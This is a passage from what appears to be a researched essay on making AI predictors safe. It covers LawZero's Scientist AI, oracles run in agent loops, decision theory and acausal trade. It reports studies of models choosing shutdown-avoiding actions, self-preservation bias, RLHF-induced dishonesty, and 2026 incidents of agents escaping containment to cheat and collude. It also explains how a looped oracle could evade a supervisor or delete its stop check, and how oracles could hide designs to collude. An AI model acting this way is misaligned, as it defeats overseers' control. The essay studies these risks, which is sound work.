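The theorem addresses harm from the predictor's own hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the theorem does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that people build on the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues would prevent misuse by restricting access, limiting users to factual questions and refusing questions about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug.

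Bengio and colleagues also leave out malicious prompts and manipulated training data, and they do not show that the guarantee holds when several predictors interact. Two systems might each release a forecast that would be safe alone, but the two forecasts together could start a run.

Even for a single predictor, the theorem measures danger by P_n, not by what would actually happen. If the records contain no sign that forecasts can start runs, a predictor may be safe according to P_n and still start one. The guardrail also checks one release at a time, while A_safe limits the total. Suppose α is 0.1 and A_safe is 1. Twenty answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09 would all pass, but if the increases were additive, they would total 1.8. Designers have to check, or assume, that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would keep the total within A_safe.

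### Goals that training did not ask for

An inner optimiser is a part of a trained network that searches for ways to reach some goal. Training might produce one because searching helps with prediction, and its goal might be something other than accuracy. Consequence invariance does not directly exclude this, since it restricts what training rewards, not what forms inside the network.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever the cause of a predictor's errors. To do serious harm, an inner optimiser would have to make the predictor underestimate harm many times. The training objective penalises such errors, and the design requires enough training questions about harm to expose them. If training reached J = 0, the predictor would equal P_n and could not pursue a separate aim through its answers.

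This reply works better against an optimiser whose goal requires constant dishonesty than against one that answers honestly until a rare opportunity arises. If the second kind lies on one question in a million, and each lie adds 1 to the loss on that question, its average loss rises by only a millionth, which ordinary errors could easily mask. The bound still holds, but C_bad might be large if the abilities that make a network a good predictor, such as planning, also make it more likely to contain an optimiser. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental links of this kind. They suggest comparing networks with equal loss to see whether anything visible during training, such as the size of the parameter updates, predicts which are dangerous.

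In the forum discussion, the commenter who defended outcome-free training agreed that nobody understands networks well enough to rule out an accidental agent. Another participant pointed out that a fair comparison should hold ability constant. If a predictor trained this way needs much more computing power to be equally useful, the extra computing power could make an accidental agent more likely.

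### Beliefs that cannot be put into words

A forecaster might represent internally that a bank's accounts are false and still give the answer a deceived auditor would give. Getting a system to report such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and two colleagues described in 2021.

The Scientist AI distinguishes "x is true" from "someone claimed x". This is a partial remedy, because the predictor can be questioned about whether x is true rather than about what an auditor would say. The Explainer must also state the intermediate claims behind an answer, and the predictor's probabilities for those claims are used to calculate the result. An explanation that merely sounded plausible would make the probabilities inconsistent with one another, which training penalises.

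Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not fully solve the problem. A network may have internal representations that it can't express as statements, and an inner optimiser could exploit them while producing coherent explanations. They argue that the guarantee doesn't require a full solution, because such an optimiser would still have to make coordinated errors about harm. This reply is only as strong as the case that R_shell and C_bad are small.

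The factual form may also not acquire its intended meaning. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the records would be claims, so a network might learn to treat "x is true" as "well-informed people say x". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain many claims by different people, but they list this as an assumption for experiments to test. A good test would need cases where well-informed people were all wrong, because elsewhere the two meanings give the same answers.

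### Earlier answers in later training data

The guarantee covers one training run on a fixed set of records. Developers will later want to train on newer records, which will include events that the predictor's earlier answers helped to cause. Bengio and colleagues permit this if the events enter the new run as ordinary records. The current predictor's training would not reward it for influencing future data, because that training uses only the old data.

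That is a good answer for any single predictor, but effects can build up over several generations of predictors. Suppose the system publishes a forecast giving each of a hundred banks a 50 percent chance of failure, and 40 of them fail. If the new records include the forecasts, the next predictor can learn how depositors respond to them. If they don't, it may learn that such banks are fragile regardless of the forecast. The developers would then be in the retraining cycle that Perdomo and colleagues studied. That cycle does not reward steering, but it can still move forecasts and outcomes far from where they started.

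Customers could also reintroduce selection by outcomes. The definition in the 2026 paper does not allow the results of using one predictor to shape the selection of future ones. But customers make that kind of selection when they drop a forecaster with a poor record and keep its rival. LawZero can control its training procedure, but it cannot control whether customers compare track records.

### Measurement and tests so far

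Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly, so they propose tests that could prove an optimistic estimate wrong. Researchers would produce many networks, sort them by loss and search each narrow band for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would prove little. If 1,000 random draws from a band contained no dangerous predictor, researchers could say with 95 percent confidence only that the share was below about 0.3 percent. A C_bad of 333 would then be enough to make the bound uninformative. To show with the same confidence that the share was below one in a billion, they would need about three billion draws with no dangerous predictor, and each draw from a low-loss band would have to be a network that predicts well by chance. They would also need P_n, which nobody can compute exactly, to judge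 whether each network was dangerous. The theorem shows which quantities must be small for the design to be safe, but researchers cannot yet use it to calculate the risk.

Few tests of these designs have been published. The experiment with 26 invented companies tested the counterfactual oracle. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described work on the Scientist AI as under way, with much still to do. The July 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it lists empirical validation as future work. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions of the predictor. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*

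The predictor in the 2026 paper is trained from scratch, because the safety argument relies on training with contextualized records alone. As a more modest experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model on contextualized records with the new objective, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

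## Predictors that imitate agents or run in a loop

Even if a design like LawZero's produces a capable predictor with no aims of its own, the people who use it will still have aims. They may ask it for plans, have it predict what some agent would write, or connect it to a program that carries out its answers. If these uses lead to deception, the pursuit of power or resistance to shutdown, the dangers in premise 4 do not require an agent inside the predictor.

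### Asking for a plan

Karnofsky's tool calculates the best action and shows it to the user. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* reproduces a short program in which he tried to make this precise. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, uses a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of each possible action, and passes the highest-scoring action to a function named "report".

Yudkowsky objected that no program could check every possible action. It took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube position needs at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. On harder problems, a planner would return whatever good plan its search happened to reach, so the plan would depend on the search method as well as the user's goal.

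Reporting the plan is also harder than it sounds. Someone who asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move would get a tree of billions of move sequences, and an oracle asked for a cancer cure might return a DNA sequence that no human could check. Designers would therefore want the oracle to explain its answers. Yudkowsky describes this more formally as a program that models the user, predicts how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation based on that predicted effect on the user.

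Yudkowsky took an example of the danger from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Bur's example depends on what the program scores. Karnofsky's program scores each plan as if someone had carried it out:

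choose the plan a that maximises E[U | do(carry out a)].

Bur's oracle scores each text by what happens once the patient has read it:

choose the text o that maximises E[U | do(show o)].

Only Bur's rule can select the hopeless prognosis, because the prognosis is not a plan. Karnofsky's tool avoids this failure as long as it displays its plans in a fixed format, as a map displays a route. But Yudkowsky is right that a fixed format won't be enough for plans that people can't follow without help, and people would most want a powerful oracle for those plans.

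### Honest answers that do harm

In the forum discussion comparing oracles with agents, one participant asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could still exert optimisation pressure on the world. For example, people might ask it what code to put into a robot and simply install the answer.

A truthful answer from an oracle could still cause harm. Suppose a regulator asks which of a million possible measures would lead to the fewest reported bank failures this year, and carries out the answer. Picking the best of a million measures steers events as precisely as about 20 successive yes-or-no choices would. But the measure that minimises *reported* failures may be to postpone the reports. The harm would then come from the regulator asking for fewer reported failures when it wanted fewer actual failures.

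*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar case from the work on eliciting latent knowledge. A predictor forecasts what cameras will show, and its users always choose the action that leads to the largest number of happy people on camera. The users could easily end up with people who only look happy. Hubinger and colleagues think that planning directly with such a predictor would probably require access to its internal information about the actual state of the world.

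Ordinary errors also cause problems. If a thousand measures would each give a bank a 50 percent chance of survival, and an oracle's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest estimate will typically be about 66 percent. Asking the oracle for the best measure selects its largest overestimate, even though the oracle is not biased towards any measure.

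Defenders of oracles can reply that the questioner supplied the goal. A forum post, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs, as a machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal. The two may not differ while the calculation runs, but they do afterwards. A regulator can ask an oracle how to strengthen a bank and then, for a stress test, how to bring it down, and the oracle will answer both questions equally well. An agent that wanted the bank to survive would have a reason to give a bad answer to the second. People can also plan for a goal they don't hold, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in.

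This reply shows that the oracle need not have a goal, but not that its plan is safe. Tarsney's argument that extra options never hurt applies to any search for the best way to achieve something, including a search on someone else's behalf. If the regulator asks for the plan most likely to keep a bank solvent for ten years, the best plan may well include gaining emergency powers and making it hard for a successor to cancel them. The plan would then involve gaining power even though the oracle doesn't seek it, and anyone who carried out the plan without reading it would supply the agency the oracle lacks.

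Having a person carry out the system's plan gives some protection. One defender of oracles in the forum discussion considered plans much less worrying than automatic loops, which seems right for short plans that people read. But a long plan can include instructions for what to do if the board objects or the newspapers find out, and someone who follows it will work around opposition much as an agent would. Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and cites Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback.

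### Predicting what an agent would write

Language models raise a different problem, because most of the text they learn from was written by people pursuing goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a version of what is often called the simulator view. On this view, a language model learns to predict text in pretraining, and to do this well it has to model the people in the text, including their beliefs and desires. Further training then refines one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

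In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A purely pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference that spoiled her chances. To predict this, the model had to represent David's ambition, but it did not need any ambition itself. If someone had connected David's actions in the story to a real email account, though, a real employer would have received the reference.

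The characters a predictor imitates can also be AIs. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal it should not reveal, the model continued the text by giving the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that its training rewarded this goal. It more likely came from the many texts that use a paperclip-making AI as an example.

Hubinger and colleagues examine what this means for people who use such models as oracles. They compare the data a language model learns from to the output of a camera pointed at the world. In this comparison, a prompt is like an observation, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced it. Users could use this by describing a researcher who starts a project and asking for the report written a year later.

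The trouble is that the predicted author may be an AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that people wrote 99 percent of the documents in a field and AI systems wrote 1 percent. One human document in 10,000 reaches the quality that a prompt demands, and so does one AI document in ten. The chance that an AI wrote a document of this quality is then

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.91.

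A user who asks for better work than people usually produce is therefore mostly asking for a prediction of what an AI would write. If that AI would hide a flaw in its work, an accurate prediction includes the flaw.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed carefully choosing prompts so that the model predicts trustworthy humans. They considered this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. One obstacle is that a prompt can supply only observations, which don't guarantee the facts they suggest. The words "New York Times" at the top of a page suggest that the newspaper published what follows, but anyone can type them. Long chains of reasoning need the same care, because a user can trust them only if the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at every step.

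### Pretraining and further training compared

If harmful behaviour came from imitation alone, it should already appear in models trained only to predict text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

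The purely pretrained models chose the harmful action at these rates:

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1 percent of the training data. They described situations like those in the article scenarios, but the good examples also improved choices in the textbook scenarios, for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents.

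A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so 45 percent is not evidence of a drive for power. But the differences between the models do show that a predictor's choices in the role of an AI depend on the text about AIs in its training data. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training. After this training, and with an added prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, and the one trained on additional good examples chose it 9 percent of the time. The prompt accounts for part of the fall from 45 to 34 percent. The further training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks, which commercial developers now use heavily.

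Further training can also make models *less* honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. When the model had no information about whether a feature was good, it claimed the feature was good in 20.9 percent of cases before this training and 84.5 percent after. When the feature was not good, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. People tend to like good news, so their ratings can reward it even when it is false.

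*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) traced a related fault, in which models silently depart from the task they were given, through successive stages of training. In one controlled run without safety data, training on example answers opened a gap of 8.7 percentage points, and later preference training, on pairs of better and worse answers, added another 11.5. Imitation alone therefore produced over 40 percent of the total gap.

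The goal can also come from the prompt. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to each other in roles such as a house seller and a buyer. The seller's instructions were to persuade the buyer to view the house, and did not mention deception. Across eight models and four kinds of dialogue, about 26 percent of turns were deceptive. Models trained on human feedback averaged 43 percent, but the models came from several developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The effect of reinforcement learning on honesty depends on what it rewards. When Abdulhai and colleagues used it to penalise misleading the listener, deception was 77.6 percent lower than in other models trained to follow instructions.

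*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation. Each model saw the test scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better replacement, and recommended whether to switch. It judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one and switching when it played the new one. The rate exceeded 40 percent for most models, including GPT-5.2 at 61.3 percent, but was 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

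Random answers would give a rate of 25 percent, but they would produce the opposite inconsistency just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that extremely rare. The models therefore did favour whichever system they were playing. This could reflect a drive to survive or just role-play done well, since a salesperson for either system would argue the same way. The rate also varied within a single model. With the same parameters, Qwen3-8B scored 41.6 percent when it reasoned before answering and 85.6 percent when it did not. All 23 models had some training after pretraining, so the test can't show what pretraining alone would produce.

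In a more direct comparison, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and stopped just before the result. One task was among those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers and the other among those it least prefers. In one version, the model predicted the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The pretrained model it was built from usually stayed close to 50 percent for both. The further training had apparently biased the prediction towards an outcome the assistant would like, even though the model was continuing the user's words and not the assistant's. A bank forecaster with this fault would pose the danger that LawZero's design tries to prevent.

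Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all the agency in such a model belongs to the assistant character. The underlying network might simulate the character without having any goals of its own, or it might have goals and play the character to achieve them. A simple mechanism for choosing between characters could also mislead users without anything in the model intending to deceive them. Suppose a model can play Alice, who is well informed up to 2025, and Bob, whose information ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, but his answer misleads the user about what information the model has.

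A commenter on *the persona selection model* expects pretrained models to be harmless and expects more reinforcement learning to distort the existing character rather than replace it. Marks and colleagues think much more training after pretraining would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. However, they did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially. On present evidence, pretraining supplies the characters and much of their conduct, but the clearest sign of a preference that affects predictions appears only after further training.

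### A loop in a few lines

Even a predictor without any such preference can become part of an agent. A programmer could write:

```
goal = "keep the bank solvent"
history = []
while not told_to_stop():
    accounts = read_accounts()
    action = ask_oracle(goal, accounts, history)
    result = execute(action)
    history.append((accounts, action, result))
```

This is an oracle in a loop. The oracle appears in only one line, and each question to it includes the results of everything tried so far. The same method would work for driving if a program queried the oracle many times a second about how to turn the wheel.

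Feedback makes the program much better at reaching its goal. If a plan has ten steps and each works 90 percent of the time, someone who carries it out without checking the results succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. If the program detects each failure and can try a step up to three times, with independent attempts, it succeeds about 99 percent of the time.

Human opposition is also a failure that the program can detect. Suppose a supervisor cancels a transfer. The program includes the cancellation in its next question to the oracle, and the most accurate answer may be to split the money into transfers too small to need approval. The oracle has only answered a question about solvency correctly, but the program as a whole has evaded its supervisor. If the possible actions include editing the program, the best answer might even be to delete the line that checks for an instruction to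 stop. The programmer could instead ask for the best action that the supervisor would approve of, but would then have to define approval precisely enough to exclude approval gained by deception.

### Where the agency is

One forum analysis splits agency into goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act in the world), situational awareness and planning capacity. A human normally has all four, but organisations often divide them up. A company's goal may be to make money for its shareholders, while its board plans and its employees supply much of the information and do the work.

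The bank program also divides these among its parts. Its goal is a line of text that a programmer typed. The execute function and the payment system behind it provide the implementation capacity, and the oracle provides the planning. Situational awareness comes from both the oracle's general knowledge and the accounts and history.

Changing one part at a time shows what each contributes. If the programmer replaces "solvent" with "insolvent", the same oracle will help to ruin the bank. If the programmer installs a better oracle, the program pursues the same goal more skilfully. If the execute function only prints the action, the program becomes Karnofsky's tool. No part alone is an agent in the sense that matters for the bank, but the combination is. This agrees with the result of the causal test, under which an oracle and a program that acts on its answers together form an agent.

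The answer changes if the oracle has a goal of its own. The forum analysis compares such a goal to an adviser's ulterior motive and considers it conceivable that developers will struggle to build strong planners without one. A model with a preference like the one in the coin experiment would bring that preference into every program that used the model, whatever goal the programmer typed. Inspectors therefore have to examine both the code and the model. The code around LawZero's predictor also selects outputs for their consequences, but people can read its selection rules.

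### The pressure to automate

Gwern argues that tools will turn into agents because agents are more useful. For example, people want to reach their destination, not just get good advice about the route. Human approval also limits speed. If a person's checks take a share h of the time for each decision, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. If staff checks account for half the delay at a trading firm, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed.

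People may even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and chess programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Karnofsky expected software to stay naturally in the role of adviser, but Yudkowsky had argued that most software already acts without human approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

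The argument from speed is strong where fractions of a second matter and weak elsewhere. A regulator who decides each month which banks to inspect loses almost nothing by spending an hour reviewing the forecasts. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps. But many of Gwern's examples are choices about computing, such as which part of an image to examine closely or how long to work on a problem. An oracle can make these choices without any goal outside its own calculation. The argument is stronger for choosing which new data to collect, because a system that can run experiments will often learn faster than one that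 has to wait for someone else's results.

Byrnes used the economic argument in favor of oracles, in a post since partly disowned. Byrnes argued that whatever safe system people build, someone will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so governments and companies will have to agree on a limit at some point. Byrnes thought they might as well stop at oracles, which could already provide most of the benefits, including advice on how to build better oracles or safe agents. It might also be harder for a rogue employee to turn an oracle into an unrestrained agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent.

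The bank program counts against that last claim, since seven lines of code turned an oracle into an agent. Byrnes allowed that the barrier might not exist, and that it would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it. A company that answered questions only on its own computers, and refused to answer thousands of linked questions about what to do next, would keep some barrier. Restricting a system to lighting pixels on a screen would not be enough by itself, because another program can read the screen. A commenter doubted that governments and companies would respect such limits, since removing people from decisions can be an advantage when it allows faster reactions.

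### Agents in use in 2026

By 2026, developers had largely chosen agents for long technical tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including AI systems that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. In another example, AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A human reviewer would have had to read about 36,000 lines a day to keep up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so many more people could afford to run such systems.

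These agents are more than neutral predictors in a loop, because the model inside the loop is also outcome-trained, in the sense used for oracles. Bengio explained in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that developers first train models to imitate human text and then reward them for solving problems, completing tasks with software tools and pleasing raters. Bengio suggests that imitation passes on the goals of human writers, including self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning adds a tendency to choose actions for their results. After training, the system behaves as if it were still being rewarded. Bengio offers these as hypotheses about what caused the year's incidents.

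In those incidents, according to Bengio, agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid being caught. They also worked together towards goals nobody had given them, such as cyber attacks. Since these agents had outcome-based training and also acted in a loop, we can't tell from the incidents how much each contributed to this behaviour.

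## Influence without causation

Premise 1 survives only as the claim that an agent must be organised so that what it favours determines what it does. People usually assume that an agent also works by causing the outcomes it favours. Some decision theorists think this is too narrow, because a choice can be relevant to an outcome it does not cause. If they are right, a sealed oracle might pick its answers for the sake of events they can't causally affect.

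### Playing against an exact copy

The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*, a woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms with no way to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Her payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
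| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, she compares what each act would cause. Her choice has no effect on her twin's, so she assigns the same probability p to her twin cooperating whichever act she considers. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000p and defecting $1,000,000p + $1,000, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, she compares the outcomes she should expect given each choice. If she cooperates, so does her twin, and she gets $1,000,000. If she defects, she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates. If the twins make the same choice only with probability r, her expected payoff is 1,000,000r dollars from cooperating and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r dollars from defecting, so cooperating is still better whenever r is above 0.5005.

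Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against her twin treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that the twin is also computing. She asks which output would be best, and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other.

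Evidential and functional decision theory can recommend different actions when an act correlates with an outcome for some reason other than a computation of the agent's decision. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the usual reading, an evidential reasoner refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision. Defenders of evidential theory reply that the evidential reasoner would notice her craving, which already gives her that evidence, so smoking would add none.

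MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the three theories in the notation of causal graphs. Let D be the act, D̃ the rule that produces it and U the agent's utility. The agent maximises:

- causal: E[U | do(D = d)]
- evidential: E[U | D = d]
- functional: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

The functional formula leads to cooperation only if the intervention changes what the source code computes wherever it runs, which affects both twins' machines. Changing the program in just one machine would not affect the other. Pearl's notion of causation is the physical one, which covers changes to a single machine, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli call the other notion logical. They think the difference matters for AI because anyone with a program's code or parameters can duplicate it, whereas people almost never meet exact copies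 of themselves.

### A sealed forecaster and its copy

Suppose engineers run two exact copies of the bank forecaster on the same question about a sound bank. Nobody reads copy A's answer, but depositors read copy B's. The copies receive identical inputs and use no randomness, so they give the same answer, and neither can tell which copy it is. As before, publishing "high risk" instead of "low risk" raises the bank's chance of failure from 5 to 30 percent.

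If the copies only calculate probabilities, the match doesn't affect what they print. Suppose instead that the forecaster prefers the bank to survive, and that it values printing "high risk" for its own sake as much as it values a 20-point cut in the bank's risk.

A causal reasoner gives itself a 50 percent chance of being B. Printing "high risk" therefore adds 12.5 points to the bank's risk on average, which is less than 20, so it prints "high risk". An evidential or functional reasoner takes into account that B will print the same answer whether or not the reasoner is B. Printing "high risk" then adds the full 25 points, so it prints "low risk".

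Now suppose that the engineers tell A that nobody will read its answer, and that A still has good reason to expect B's answer to match its own. For a causal reasoner the cost of printing "high risk" drops to zero. For an evidential or functional reasoner it stays at 25. A causal reasoner in a sealed box may thus care about readers because it might be the copy they are reading, and this concern ends once it learns where it is. The others care because of the match, which can outlast the uncertainty. (Two causal reasoners with this information would stop matching, since B would print "low risk".)

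The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can you control the past*. Some writers have argued that causal decision theory can recommend cooperation because an agent may not know whether it is the original or a simulation. Carlsmith replies that this works only if all the copies care about the same thing. In the twins' dilemma, each player wants money for herself, and defecting pays $1,000 more whichever twin she is. Carlsmith would still cooperate if the twins wore different-colored hats, so that each could tell who she was, as long as their choices remained strongly correlated.

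Premise 2 is true of copy A, because none of its answers changes anything outside. Yet if A reasoned by evidential or functional decision theory, it would pick its answer for the sake of the bank. Premise 1 is therefore too narrow if it means that agents can aim only at what they cause. The causal test in *Discovering Agents* could miss A's aim, because the test relies on a system ceasing to respond to an outcome once the system's output no longer affects it. A modeller could avoid this mistake by treating the copies' shared policy as a single variable, which does affect the bank through B.

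### Whether correlation is control

Carlsmith thinks agents have a kind of control over their copies. If two copies of a deterministic program receive identical inputs, one can make any words it likes appear on the other's distant whiteboard by writing them on its own whiteboard. It cannot make the two boards differ, even if it is offered ten million dollars to do so.

Causal theorists answer that this confuses a sign with a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is good evidence that the twin cooperates but does not cause the twin to do so. When critics point out that cooperators end up richer, a causal theorist can reply that they merely had better options. A cooperator whose twin also cooperates could have had $1,001,000 but takes $1,000,000. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow,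 in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, describes the evidential theorist's error more narrowly, as managing the wrong kind of news.

The causal theorists are right that the sealed copy, A, adds no danger of its own. All the harm to the bank goes through B, and B would print the same thing if engineers destroyed A before it answered. But A may still take the match between its answer and B's into account when it compares its possible answers. If it does, the match will affect which answer it gives, whether or not philosophers would say that A controls B's output.

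### Oracles that help each other

Oracles used on different occasions, or several used at once, can be correlated and can also causally affect one another. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that are kept hidden, but the answers it publishes may influence what it has to predict later.

Suppose such an oracle forecasts a bank's risk every week. If it publishes a forecast 10 points below the true risk, depositors stay calm and the next week's risk is 10 percent instead of 20. Understating the risk by 10 points in a hidden forecast adds 0.1², or 0.01, to its expected squared penalty. A causal reasoner that minimizes only this week's penalty therefore forecasts the true risk, since nothing it does now can change last week. An evidential or functional reasoner takes into account that the same system faced the same choice last week, when its forecast was almost certainly published.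 If it understates the risk now, it probably did so then, which makes this week's risk 10 percent and its expected penalty 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. If it forecasts the true risk now, it probably did so then, which makes this week's risk 20 percent and its expected penalty 0.16. It therefore understates the risk, because that gives the lower expected penalty.

This is the twins' dilemma, except that the twin is an earlier self. Some of the learners that Krueger and colleagues trained cooperated with their earlier selves in much the same way, without using anything as complex as a decision theory.

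Several oracles could have more influence than one through acausal trade. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes this as a case where two agents can't communicate, but each benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong argues that two counterfactual oracles would be enough for a dangerous trade. Each hides, in the least significant part of its answer, the design of an AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. If each oracle's answer is withheld from people one time in a hundred, independently of the other's, people will read the second oracle's answer 99% of the time that the first is scored. If they build the AI it describes, the first oracle gets a perfect score. Each oracle gets help when it is scored in return for giving help when it isn't.

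Low-bandwidth oracles could make a similar deal, each supplying a fragment of the design. Armstrong adds that whether any of this happens depends on how the oracles make decisions, what they are rewarded for and what precautions people take.

Making one oracle a causal reasoner doesn't necessarily protect it. Suppose the second oracle is certain to include an AI design in its answer, and the resulting AI will reward the first oracle only if it includes a design too. Including the design is then the first oracle's best answer on purely causal grounds. The second oracle could exploit this if it can commit itself in advance and the first can inspect its code.

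A commenter on Armstrong's post described a failure that involves no bargaining. One oracle predicts stock prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates the world as it would be without its own answer. Both forecasts encode the same AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, the stock forecast brings that AI into existence, and the AI then controls the harvests so that the yields encode it. Both forecasts are correct. But this is a self-consistent forecast split between two oracles, and the example doesn't show why training would produce it when harmless forecasts would be just as correct.

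As a remedy, the commenter suggested that each oracle predict a world in which its algorithm outputs nothing *wherever anyone computes it*, including inside other oracles' models of it. This would be like simulating a world where every calculation of the millionth digit of pi comes out as 7. In the predicted world, the other oracle would in effect be alone, and a lone counterfactual oracle was supposed to be safe. The commenter conceded that it might be hard to specify formally what counts as a computation.

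A related remedy changes how the oracle decides. The oracle first assumes that it and everything equivalent to it will give some harmless default answer, and works out how other oracles would respond. It then takes those responses as fixed and picks its best answer. An oracle that reasons this way has nothing to offer in a trade. But a rival could pretend that it would include its design whatever happened, and the oracle would also have a reason to build a successor without the restriction.

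A simpler precaution is to use one random draw for all the oracles, so that their answers are hidden at the same time. No oracle's score would then depend on another's published answer from the same round. One company could do this for its own systems, but competitors would have to agree to it, and it would not remove the influence of answers from earlier weeks.

Armstrong's hidden blueprint is far-fetched for an ordinary forecaster, since the oracles would need to design a powerful AI and people would need to build it. Milder coordination requires much less. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out that several safety proposals rely on AI systems monitoring one another, in the hope that each will betray the others. Systems that cooperate with their copies might collude instead, which is a reason not to check a model's work only with copies of that model.

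### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016 Paul Christiano described another kind of influence, which would not require the predictor to have preferences. Mark Xu set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data. Before any data arrive, it gives a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the Solomonoff prior. Once data arrive, the predictor drops the programs that got them wrong and bases its forecasts on the rest.

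The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, and some very short programs simulate universes. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would be enough to encode the Game of Life (a grid world with simple rules and complicated behaviour), a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. They could discover that their universe's laws are simple, and infer that events there affect the forecasts of anyone who uses this prior.

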